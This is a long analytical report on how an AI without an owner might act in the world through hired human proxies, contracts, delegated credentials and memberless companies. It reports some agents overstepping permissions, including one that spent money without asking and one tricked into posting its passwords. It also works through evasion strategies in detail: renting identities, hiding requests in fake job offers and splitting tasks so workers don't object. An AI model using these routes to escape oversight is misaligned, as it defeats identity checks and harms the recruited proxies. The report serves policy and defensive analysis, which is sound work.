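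It is hard to tell how many of the customers are programs. In February, a third of the listings came through channels designed for software, but people can use those too. In May, 72 of the 779 listings carried a label naming an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 display names. The labels are unreliable, since in February the site had labelled every listing that came through the software channels as human. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. The site is therefore weak evidence that AIs are hiring people for their own purposes, but it shows what people will consider doing for a stranger.

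Several of the February listings asked workers to pass a check for somebody else:

| Task | Pay offered | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Open Gmail and Google Voice accounts | $12–15 each, up to 100 workers | 87 and 8, for two listings |
| Supply a verified account on a financial platform | $150 | 35 |
| Help with one-time login codes | $60 | 79 |
| Register with a cryptocurrency exchange, including its KYC check | $3–5 in cryptocurrency | – |
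| Stand in for a software engineer at interviews and daily meetings | $60 an hour | – |

These are the prices offered, and so few places were filled that the real prices may be higher. Applying is also free for workers. Still, 35 people were willing to at least discuss selling a verified financial account through a public website, under a profile that might carry their name.

The marketplace could refuse such listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm by their count. They wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A customer could also reword a request to get past them. Filters like these would stop careless customers more often than they would stop a capable AI.

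Workers also take risks. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. YeckehZaare found that 31% of listings in May asked workers for identifying information, though in some cases this may have been only a name. A worker who has been cheated may ask for payment in advance next time, and an honest AI customer would then bear more of the risk.

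### Whether people would agree

An AI could also approach people outside any marketplace and persuade them to help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In a further study, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

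The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce and how quickly. After practising with a coaching tool, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. An AI recruiting proxies by text message would not have that limit.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign of AI's persuasive ability being used outside experiments, although every political campaign could buy it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also expects real influence to be harder than the studies suggest. People in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, whereas most people delete messages from strangers. It is also much easier to persuade someone to donate to a famous charity than to lend their passport. Mythos 5 tried and failed to persuade two software maintainers to accept its code.

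These objections are stronger against an AI that wants to change an election than against one that wants ten helpers. If one person in 1,000 agreed to help, an AI that wrote to 100,000 people would find 100 proxies. If one in 500 of the other 99,900 reported the request, their bank, the police or the messaging company would receive about 200 complaints. An AI can reduce this number by choosing whom it approaches, or by hiding the request inside an ordinary-looking job offer.

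Such job offers rely on deception. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Experiments on persuasion are therefore weak evidence of how many people would fall for an invented payroll job, and the history of fraud is a better guide.

### People who already do this for humans

CAPTCHA solving is the oldest and cheapest trade of this kind. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a 2010 study by Motoyama and colleagues found prices as low as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. That is within the range that services charge today, though software now does some of the work. At $1 per thousand, someone who solved a CAPTCHA every ten seconds would earn 36 cents an hour, even if the service took no cut. People accept such pay only where other work is scarce. They also run almost no risk, since nobody prosecutes people for solving CAPTCHAs.

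Accounts and credentials sell for more when they are tied to a person's identity. Press reports in 2023 described buyers in China paying about $30 for a World ID that someone in a poorer country had obtained by having their eyes scanned. Singapore's government said in 2024 that police were investigating seven people for offering to buy and sell accounts and tokens from the same project. Iris scanning had correctly established that each seller was a different person, but it did not stop them from selling.

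Money mules take a larger risk by receiving stolen money in their own bank accounts and passing it on, usually for a share. In an operation that Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated in the second half of 2023, police forces and banks identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters. Police arrested 1,013 people, about one for every 11 identified. So criminals can recruit thousands of people with real accounts, and banks can find them in similar numbers, though nobody knows how many mules the operation missed.

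The closest precedent for an AI holding a steady job comes from North Korea, which has placed programmers in American jobs under false names. The programmer works from abroad. Someone in the United States receives the employer's laptop, keeps it running at home and lets the programmer control it over the internet, so the employer sees an American address.

Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" in Arizona for about three years, after a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn. According to the US Justice Department, the workers she helped used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850.

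Other Americans lent the workers their identities. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three men who had done this. One, who was serving in the army at the time, received at least $51,397, while the other two received less than $5,000 each. Two of the three also appeared for employers' drug tests in place of the workers. Earlier that year, investigators had searched 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

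An AI could replace the programmer abroad. It would not need a salary, and it can already do much of the work. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked groups use AI to create the false identities that get them hired. The AI would still need an American host wherever an employer sends a laptop or wants to see somebody in person. Recruiting a host seems feasible, since Chapman's recruiter needed only an online message, and the scheme lasted three years.

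### Ten proxies and ten thousand

The earlier formula shows how the difficulty grows with the number of proxies. The table uses the price of $187.50 per account and again assumes that banks close a quarter of the accounts each month. It also assumes that one proxy in 100 eventually tells the bank or the police.

| | 10 proxies | 10,000 proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first set of accounts | $1,875 | $1,875,000 |
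| New accounts needed each month | 2 or 3 | 2,500 |
| Monthly cost of replacements | $469 | $468,750 |
| Expected number who tell | 0.1 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody tells | 90% | Practically zero |

Costs grow in proportion to the number of accounts, so if each account covers its own costs, an AI could afford 10,000 as easily as ten. Secrecy gets harder to keep much faster than costs rise. Even if each proxy had only a one in 10,000 chance of ever talking, an AI with 10,000 proxies would have just a 37% chance that none of them did. The table also leaves out replacement proxies, who might also talk.

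The price would probably rise too. An AI that needs ten people can choose those who charge little, are discreet and are easy to reach. To find 2,500 new people every month, it would have to accept less suitable people, pay more, or advertise so widely that the police would notice. Adler and colleagues point out that reliance on human labour has so far limited the scale and quality of online deception. AI removes that limit from writing messages and running accounts, but the limit returns if the AI needs a separate person for every account.

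Having one proxy handle many identities is one way round this. If each host handled 68 identities, as Chapman did, 10,000 identities would need only about 147 hosts. But in her case a single search of one house exposed the whole operation there, whereas a proxy who handles one account can give away only that account and whatever connects it to others.

Those connections can be damaging even when the proxies have never met. Each proxy leaves a face, a device, an address and a record of payments. If the same cryptocurrency wallet paid all ten, an investigator who found one proxy could look for the other nine. Using ten wallets would help, but the AI would have to move money between them without leaving a trail.

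### Proxies who keep the money

The bank treats the money in an account as belonging to the person who opened it. If she changes the password and spends the money, an AI without an owner cannot go to the police or sue her. It could threaten her or offer to pay her more, but most of the time it would lose the money.

The AI can try to make honesty more profitable than theft. Suppose it pays a proxy $50 a month. If banks close a quarter of such accounts each month, an account lasts four months on average, so she can expect about $200 if she stays honest. If the account holds $300, she would gain more by taking it. If banks closed only a tenth of the accounts each month, she could expect about $500 from staying honest and would have a reason to leave the $300 alone.

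Policing by banks therefore also makes proxies less loyal. In this example, the AI could not safely keep more than $200 in any account. To hold $20,000, it would need 100 proxies and would pay them a total of $5,000 a month, a quarter of the money they held. A person with a bank account pays almost nothing to keep the same sum. People who helped willingly or out of fear of the AI would cost less, but it would be hard to find 100 of either.

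Proxies may also find an AI easy to cheat. The makers of Cass introduced it to a software engineer called George, who was Fry using another phone number, and told it not to share anything sensitive with him. When George claimed that the agent's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it, Cass handed over its usernames and passwords and then posted them on a public website, according to Human Resources Director. A more careful agent might not have been fooled, but anyone an AI hires has a reason to look for a trick that works.

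### Checking the face again

The usual defense against credential rental is to recheck the holder's face periodically, as World ID can. This works against outright sale because the buyer cannot produce the seller's face, and someone in Kenya who sold an account for $30 two years ago may have changed phones and forgotten about it.

A willing credential holder can look into her phone for a face check whenever the AI prompts her. The two men who took drug tests for North Korean workers went to much more trouble.

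Repeated checks still raise the price of an account, because an AI that could have bought it outright must instead rent it and keep its owner available. If a website asked for a face ten times a month at random moments and allowed five minutes to respond, the owner would have to stay near her phone all day. She might want $100 a month for this instead of $150 once, and an account that earns the AI $80 a month would then lose money. However, the website would have to interrupt honest users just as often, and the owner could spread the inconvenience over several customers by renting out accounts on many websites at once.

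Regular checks also give the holder power over the AI. Each time it needs her face, she can ask for more money or refuse. If the account contains $2,000, the AI should be willing to pay nearly that much to avoid being locked out. A website can strengthen her position by requiring a face check before an important action, such as a large payment, and showing her what she is about to approve. A holder who believed she was helping a small shoe company might stop if she saw the money going to a cryptocurrency exchange.

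### A person who can refuse, talk or be punished

An AI that recruits a person to pass a bank's identity check involves someone who can refuse to continue, whereas an AI that uses forgeries deals only with software and perhaps a reviewer.

It is uncertain how often people would refuse to pass a check for an AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work on a policy question with an AI agent. At each step, the agent favoured one of two reasonable methods, picked at random. The analysts chose the method it favoured 86% of the time, and more than half later said that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Following the agent harmed nobody because both methods were reasonable, and people might resist more if an AI asked them to lie to a bank. But the result is a reason not to rely on a person just because one is present, whether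 that person is a nominee director or an official who defers to an AI.

People are also less likely to refuse when they see only a small part of a plan. Mehta and Deshkumar imagine one worker who opens accounts and another who speaks for their supposed owner, neither of whom knows about the other. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents can commit physical crimes this way, through people they hire online. If each task looks harmless, none of the workers has a reason to object, and a court may find that none of them intended a crime.

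Imprisoning a proxy does not deter the AI, but it may deter the next person the AI approaches. The threat of prison works best on people who know they are doing something wrong, and does little to deter those who believe they have found a job. For them, a timely warning from the bank may be more useful. If a customer opening an account says her new employer asked her to, the bank could tell her immediately that this is how people become money mules.

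Threatening every proxy with prosecution can also keep them quiet. A woman who realises in her second month that her employer does not exist may carry on because she is afraid of the police. She would be more likely to come forward if she could report it early without being charged. Suppose such a policy raised the share of proxies who come forward from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The chance that at least one would do so would rise from 1% to 10% in a group of ten, and from 10% to 63% in a group of 100.

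## Signing contracts and who is bound when an AI agrees

After passing an identity check, an AI usually has to agree to something, such as a shop's terms or the rent for a server. If the deal goes wrong, a court may have to decide who made the promise. Under current law, a program can form a valid contract but cannot be a party to it. The contract binds the person or company that uses the program.

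### Contracts that no human has read

An online bookshop's program can confirm an order without any human at the shop reading it. The main American law on such sales is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted UETA. Under the act, the bookshop's program is an electronic agent, meaning a program that acts without a human reviewing each step.

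Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knows what they did or what terms they settled. An electronic agent can also form one with a human. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's version and uses the same wording. The commissioners' position was that the people who program and use an electronic agent supply the intention to agree, even if the agent itself cannot intend anything.

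Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*), a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An AI easily meets this condition if it has an owner, but may not otherwise.

Other countries can draw on the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 4 December 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. As under UETA, the basic rule is that a lack of human review alone does not make a contract invalid. UNCITRAL, the UN trade-law commission that drafted the model law, wanted it to cover AI systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. It avoided the word "autonomous" because it did not want to imply that such systems have a will of their own.

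### Whose promise it is

UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and their general rule is that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. If a company's computer orders stock when supplies run low and puts the company's name on the order, the company has signed it. Under this rule, the journalist whose agent bought eggs for $31 without asking probably owed the shop $31. Hannah Fry never agreed to sign the letter that Cass sent to her member of Parliament. If the letter had been an order for goods and American law had applied, the supplier could have argued that the order bound her.

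The UNCITRAL Model Law reaches a similar result in two steps. If the parties have agreed on how to decide whose act it is, for example in a trading platform's rules, a court follows that agreement. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025), relying on the standard summary of agency law that American courts use, defines an agent as somebody who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. A human assistant can meet this definition, but software does not, whatever its makers call it, because it does not agree to anything.

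An AI's owner could lose money if the law treats the AI as a tool rather than an agent. An employer whose human assistant buys a car without permission can argue that the assistant had no authority, and will often win if the seller had no good reason to think otherwise. If a tool buys the car, its owner has a weaker version of that argument. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Lior to amend agency law so that programs count as agents, which might give owners the stronger defence that employers have.

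People who shop through an AI agent also lose a protection against typing errors. Suppose a woman orders 1,000 lightbulbs from a shop's program when she meant 100. Under UETA she can cancel if the program gave her no chance to catch the mistake, as long as she reports it promptly, follows the shop's instructions for returning the bulbs and has not benefited from them. The commissioners limited this right to errors that individuals make. If her AI agent makes the mistake, she must rely on the general law of mistake, which is less generous to a careless buyer.

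### What courts have decided

The leading case is Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. B2C2's programmer had set the software to ask for ten bitcoin per ether whenever it could not find enough market prices. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine removed most of the other offers. The exchange's software then bought ether for other customers at B2C2's price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

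Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 was thinking about the price when the trades happened, so most of the judges considered what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. He had not written it to exploit a mistake that he knew others would make, so Quoine had no right to cancel the trades.

One judge disagreed because he thought it a fiction to read a programmer's intention into an algorithm at the moment it runs, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) summarise his objection in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They think the objection gets stronger as AI agents do things that nobody planned. The majority's test suits a program with fixed rules, because its author has at least chosen the price, whereas someone who trained a language model months before a trade has no view about the price of ether on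 the day.

UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining what a user of AI knew or intended, but left this to judges. They did include an optional rule that a party cannot rely on an automated act if it knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected the act. Quoine might have won under that rule, since a price 250 times too high is unlikely to look like a deliberate offer. The rule would also have helped the American car dealership whose chatbot told a joking customer in 2023 that he could have a new car for a dollar.

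In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The award was for a careless false statement rather than a broken contract, and small-claims rulings do not bind other courts, but the case is a useful example of a company failing to avoid liability by blaming its program.

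American cases have also focused on the company behind the software. In Mobley v Workday, a federal judge in California allowed a claim in 2024 that the supplier of AI hiring software, not the software itself, had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of a large group of applicants. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That suit has only just begun, and it concerns safety rather than contracts.

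None of these disputes involved an AI without an owner. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues still used Quoine to show that courts had not settled who is responsible for an autonomous system.

### Why the program cannot be a party

UETA's definition of a person covers individuals, companies, government bodies and "any other legal or commercial entity", but a program is none of these. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. Blycha and colleagues report that no legal system has yet made an AI a legal person. They doubt that doing so would work well, because a court cannot imprison an AI or otherwise make it suffer for breaking a promise.

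The scholars Hadfield and Koh describe a possible answer, in which an AI would be a legal person with assets set aside to pay court judgments. This would work only if somebody else held the assets, because a court can order a bank to pay but cannot take coins from a cryptocurrency wallet whose secret key only the AI has. An AI might instead act through a company, which the law already accepts as a party to contracts.

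### An order from an AI that nobody owns

Suppose a man starts an AI agent, gives it some cryptocurrency and loses interest. A year later the agent orders $2,000 worth of hard drives from an online shop. It pays from its own wallet and has the drives sent to the company that hosts its server. The shop's computer confirms the order.

If an AI orders from a shop and no person is clearly behind the order, it is doubtful whether there is a contract, although neither UETA nor E-SIGN makes the sale illegal. Under UETA, a transaction takes place between two or more persons, and the shop may be the only one. E-SIGN does not help either unless a court can attribute the order to somebody.

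A court might look for a person behind the AI. UNCITRAL's guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled how it worked, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. The former owner deployed it but gains nothing from the drives. The hosting company benefits a little, because a customer with more equipment may pay more, but it did not decide to buy anything. The developer of the underlying model may never have heard of the former owner or the hosting company.

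The former owner is the most likely choice, especially if he could still switch the agent off. The commissioners' notes to UETA support this, since they attribute a machine's messages to whoever operates or programs it. He could reply that he was not using the agent for anything. A judge who accepted this would have to conclude that nobody had bought the drives.

This makes no practical difference if the shop gets its money and the hosting company gets the drives. If the drives never arrive, the AI cannot sue, because courts hear claims only from persons. It also cannot ask for the payment to be reversed, as a cardholder could, because cryptocurrency payments have no such procedure. If the hosting company keeps the drives for itself, the AI cannot claim to own them.

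The shop has little reason to ask who the customer is. It has been paid in advance, the law does not require it to identify people who buy hard drives, and every extra question loses some honest customers. In most American states, a sale of goods for $500 or more normally requires a signed record, but advance payment removes that requirement once the seller accepts it.

If the shop sells on credit, it needs to know the customer's name. Suppose it lets ordinary business customers pay after 30 days, 5% of them fail to pay, and it recovers 60% of what they owe. Its expected loss on a $2,000 order is 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = $40. If it couldn't sue anyone, it would recover nothing, and more buyers would probably default. At a 30% default rate, its expected loss would be $600, three times the $200 profit it would make at a 10% margin.

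An AI without an owner can buy many things without being able to make a binding promise, as long as it pays first. It would find it much harder to get a loan, a five-year lease or an insurance policy, because the other party needs somebody to hold responsible for years. The AI could use a human proxy for these. If the proxy agreed to lend her name to a lease, the contract would probably bind her, and she might owe the full five years' rent. If the AI instead used someone's name without permission, that person could show that the signature was forged, and the landlord would have no tenant to sue.

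### Signatures that need a person

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a click on "I agree" is a signature if a person adopts it with the intention of signing. An owner can sign this way through an AI agent. When an AI without an owner clicks, no person has adopted the click as a signature, but the website records the same click. The commissioners who drafted UETA foresaw a related problem with anonymous human visitors, and wrote that the main difficulty would be proving whose click it was.

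Under European Union law, a qualified electronic signature must meet stricter requirements than other electronic signatures and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a natural person can make a qualified signature. A company can have an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from but is not a signature. Before issuing the certificate behind the signature, an approved provider must verify the person's identity, either face to face or by a method the law treats as equally reliable. There must also be a high level of confidence that only the signer controls the signing key.

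An AI could not get such a certificate in its own name. But a woman who has one could give an AI her phone and PIN, and the company receiving the document would see a valid signature. The signature is good evidence that the provider once checked her identity and that her key was used, but weaker evidence that she read the contract.

A notary adds a human witness. Many countries require one for documents such as property deeds. The notary confirms who the signer is and often that they understand what they are signing. UETA and E-SIGN allow a notary to sign electronically but do not remove the other requirements for notarization. In a 1999 example, the commissioners assumed the notary would be in the same room as the buyer.

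Most American states now allow a signer to meet the notary by video. Under the model rules that many of them follow, a notary who does not know the signer can rely on a witness who does, or on two different types of identity proofing. The notary must also record the session and usually keep the recording for ten years. In England, an individual who signs a deed still needs a witness who is physically present.

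An AI might pass the video check with a generated face, since one deceived an Arup employee on a live call. But a notary can ask unexpected questions, and the AI would also have to pass the identity proofing. If the AI sends a human proxy instead, she will probably pass, but investigators will have a recording of her face for the next ten years. The recording is a deterrent for a proxy who knows what she is doing, but not for one who believes she is signing for her new employer.

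### Admitting an AI under a person's name

Many owners do not want to hide that an AI is acting for them. For now, they may have to give it their passwords or card details, and a shop cannot tell whether the owner, the owner's AI or a thief is using them. A delegated credential is digital proof that an AI agent has a verified person's permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes one built from OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

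Their design uses three tokens, which are small digitally signed files. The first identifies the user and is the same token used in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limits. The third is the delegation itself, which the user signs. It refers to the other two, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent, and it should include an expiry date or a way to cancel it.

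Payment is a separate problem, for which the card networks have their own schemes. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both replace the card number with a substitute that a particular agent can use within limits the cardholder sets. Visa later added a way for agents to sign their requests, so a shop can tell a registered agent from other programs.

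Suppose a woman wants her agent to book a return flight to Lisbon in May for no more than $400. With South and colleagues' tokens and a card network's scheme, the purchase might go like this:

1. She logs in to her identity provider and registers the agent there.
2. She types her instructions in ordinary English. A language model turns them into exact rules, such as a list of permitted airlines, a $400 limit and an expiry date two days away.
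3. She reads the rules, corrects them if necessary and signs the delegation.
4. The agent compares flights. It needs no credential for this, because anyone can look at prices.
5. The agent chooses a $380 flight and presents the tokens. The airline checks the signatures, the expiry date and the limits, and confirms that she has not cancelled the delegation.
6. The agent pays with the substitute card number. Her bank checks that this agent may use it and that the price is within the limit.
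7. The airline issues the ticket in her name and keeps a record of the delegation.

The contract is between the woman and the airline. If the agent tries to buy a $450 ticket, both the airline and the bank have a reason to refuse. But if the agent books the second week of May when she wanted the first, it has stayed within the rules she signed, so she will probably have to pay any fee for changing the flight.

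South and colleagues want software to enforce exact rules because a language model may misread an instruction or obey a hostile message on a web page. An agent that has been tricked can still do only what its permissions allow. Translating the user's English instructions into those rules is a weak point, though. If the model writes $4,000 instead of $400 and the user signs without noticing, an airline can reasonably rely on the signature. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential that overstates an agent's authority binds the person behind it.

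The shop also has to agree to deal with agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser could shop for customers, arguing that the customers' permission did not give the browser a right to enter Amazon's website. A delegated credential shows the customer's permission clearly, but a shop can still refuse to accept it.

### World ID for agents

World's delegated credential does not name the person behind the agent. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, a person with a verified World ID can delegate it to an AI agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it. AgentKit works with x402, a system from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents pay websites. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI agents* reports that users need World's app and a supported agent,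 such as Claude Code or Codex, and that they generate an access key and link it to the agent.

World promoted this more widely in October 2026. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the app manages three types of proof, and that the strongest, proof of human, still requires a visit to an Orb. Two days later World announced a package for banks. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reports that it combined the app, AgentKit and World's tool for checking people on Zoom calls. All three already existed, so the announcement is better evidence of World's ambitions than of new technology or adoption by banks.

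A website that offers one free trial per person has good reason to want this credential. If someone runs 500 agents, the site can recognise that they belong to the same human and give that person one trial. But the credential is of little use to a seller who has not been paid. It shows that a human delegated authority to the agent but is designed to hide that person's identity, so the seller does not know whom to sue. A bank would still have to get the customer's name another way.

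The access key also needs protection, because such keys usually work for whoever holds them. OpenAI's stray agents found and used keys that people had left exposed online. If an AI without an owner found a key linked to a World ID, it might pass as a human-backed agent until the key's owner noticed, unless World had tied the key to a particular device or agent.

### Someone to hold responsible

The case for delegated credentials is that they give a shop, a court or the police a starting point for finding out who is responsible. South and colleagues also argue that websites could block bots in general but admit agents that act for verified people. Blycha and colleagues go further and propose an independent public registry that would link every AI agent to an identified legal person, and they want organisations to deal only with registered agents. They designed the system they recommend, but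 it would address the hard-drive case, since the shop could refuse an order from an unregistered agent.

This works only if the shop can tell that the customer is an AI. An unregistered agent can pretend to be a human shopper, and if the shop does not ask humans for credentials, it has no reason to ask the agent. Delegated credentials help honest agents and the shops that want their business. To keep out an AI without an owner, shops would also have to check their human customers, which would lose sales and reduce those customers' privacy.

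Identifying the person behind an AI also helps a lender less if that person has no money. An AI could pay a student $100 to sign a delegation and then run up a $50,000 debt in her name. The lender would know whom to sue but might recover almost nothing. Limits on each delegation would help, and a lender could base them on what the person can afford, as it does with a credit card.

### Permission at one moment

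A delegation proves that somebody gave permission when they signed it, but not that they are still paying attention. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away. This is convenient for a calendar app, which does the same thing every day, but an AI agent may make new plans in that time.

The man with the abandoned agent could have given it a valid delegation before he lost interest. If delegations last 90 days and people lose interest at random times, an abandoned agent would keep its credential for another 45 days on average. With seven-day delegations, the average would fall to three and a half days, but every other user would have to approve their agents 52 times a year instead of about four.

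People may also approve requests less carefully when they are asked more often. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading. The analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment followed an agent's recommendation 86% of the time, even though they were working on the problem themselves. A better compromise is to let routine purchases through and ask the user again before large or unusual ones. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from 2025, distinguishes purchases the user approves directly from those an agent makes later under signed instructions, so a shop or bank could treat them differently.

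*Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that a company called Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. Requiring a person's fingerprint for approval makes it harder for an agent to approve its own request. However, the fingerprint is evidence only about the moment it is scanned, and a willing proxy can provide one as easily as a face scan.

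Control weakens further when an agent delegates to other agents. The woman's travel agent might ask a second agent to find a hotel, which might use a third to negotiate the price. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a human consents on the spot and delegates only one step. The second agent may therefore have to reuse the woman's own token, in which case the hotel cannot tell the agent from her.

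*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes rules for such chains. Whoever delegates would have to authorise each step explicitly, and the hotel's system would have to check the whole chain. No agent could pass on more authority than it had. If the woman allowed $400, her agent could allow the hotel agent $150 of it, and the hotel agent could allow the negotiator no more than $150. She could also cancel the delegation. But according to *AI Identity*, as of April 2026 no widely used token could carry such a chain in a form others can verify.

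Even a perfect chain would identify only the person at its start. If that person is a proxy, the hotel will find a real woman who gave permission, and the chain won't show that the AI wrote the instructions and asked her to sign them.

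## Running a company and holding public office

When Andon Labs put its agent Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco, the company had to sign the lease and employ the staff because Luna couldn't. A company can sign leases and employ people because it is a legal person, separate from its owners and managers. An AI that controlled a company could do business through it without any legal standing of its own. If a company had ordered the $2,000 worth of hard drives in the earlier example, it would have owned them and could have sued if they never arrived.

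A company normally has human owners and managers who can overrule an AI or switch it off. Much therefore depends on whether the law requires a company to have them.

### A company with no members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that American law does not. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), a form popular with small businesses. Its owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. It needs no board of directors, and the members decide how it will work in a private contract called an operating agreement. The argument has four steps:

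1. A woman forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money and other assets to the company.
4. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

The company still exists and owns its assets, but no human owns or manages it. The operating agreement ties the company's decisions to the program's output, so the program controls a legal person without becoming one. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) describes the result as legal personhood for software "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

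The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under the model act that many states have followed, an LLC must close if it has had no members for 90 days in a row. But the 2006 version of that act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concludes that the founder can remove it. Another version of the argument avoids the rule by using two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so that both have a member but neither has a human owner.

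Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes Bayern's reading. He argues that the statutes treat a company without members as about to close, and that a gap in a list of mandatory rules is poor evidence that legislators wanted companies to continue forever without owners. The grace period is clearly meant to give a dead owner's family time to decide what to do with the business.

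Bayern's argument fits the law's wording better and Scherer's fits its purpose better, and American judges differ in how much weight they give to each. A ruling for Scherer might do less damage to an AI than it seems, because a dissolved LLC continues for as long as it takes to pay its debts and distribute what is left. Contracts it had already made would generally still bind it. The AI would lose the business, but the landlord and suppliers could still claim what the company owed them.

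No court seems to have ruled on such a company. Someone would have to sue first, and creditors have no reason to sue a company that pays its bills. No registry seems to have knowingly accepted one either. Most American states do not ask for the members' names when someone forms an LLC, and a member who resigns usually does not have to tell the state. A registry could therefore list such companies without knowing it, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

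Other countries might not recognise an American company that has no humans in it. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) points out that countries accept one another's companies partly because they know the forms and what people use them for, and it is unclear how far they would tolerate a novel use. A German court might accept an ordinary LLC but refuse to deal with one of this kind.

### LoPucki's warning

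In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) agrees with Bayern about the law but finds it much more worrying. A program could use a company's identity to trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that it is a program. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest helps most.

The article identifies four weaknesses in company law. Programs can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and a company can quickly switch to the law of another country or state. Governments, especially in the United States, often cannot tell who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registration fees, so a government that banned companies without human controllers would probably lose business to one that allowed them.

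On the first of these claims, LoPucki described a consensus among legal scholars in a newspaper article that year that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation, but Scherer's article shows that the agreement was not complete. The claim is also easier to defend for control than for ownership. A program can control a company with human shareholders if they always do what it recommends, however the 90-day rule is read.

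*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation", which AIs would run but humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. This is partly meant to give courts a stable unit to deal with, since a registered company remains one company even if the AI running it copies itself. A legislature would have to create this kind of entity, and doing so would have little effect on AIs that avoided registration.

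### Directors and the people on the register

A corporation is harder to run without humans than an LLC is. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs many of America's largest companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Section 155 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, but other companies can fill the remaining seats. A German private limited company needs a human managing director.

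An AI cannot meet these rules itself, but it could invent a director. Until recently that was easy in Britain, because Companies House, the company registry, largely accepted the names people typed into its forms.

Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies and the people who own or control companies have had to verify their identity. Existing directors had to do so when their company made its annual filing over the following year. Most can use a government app that compares their face with the photograph in a passport or another document. Others can go to a post office or use an authorised firm, such as an accountancy firm. Each verified person receives a personal code, which stays the same however many companies they join.

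The app has the weaknesses of any remote check, and an AI could still find a human willing to help. But the code adds a uniqueness check that the registry lacked. If one person became the director of 400 companies, Companies House could see that they all had the same director. An AI that invented 400 directors would now have to pass the identity check 400 times.

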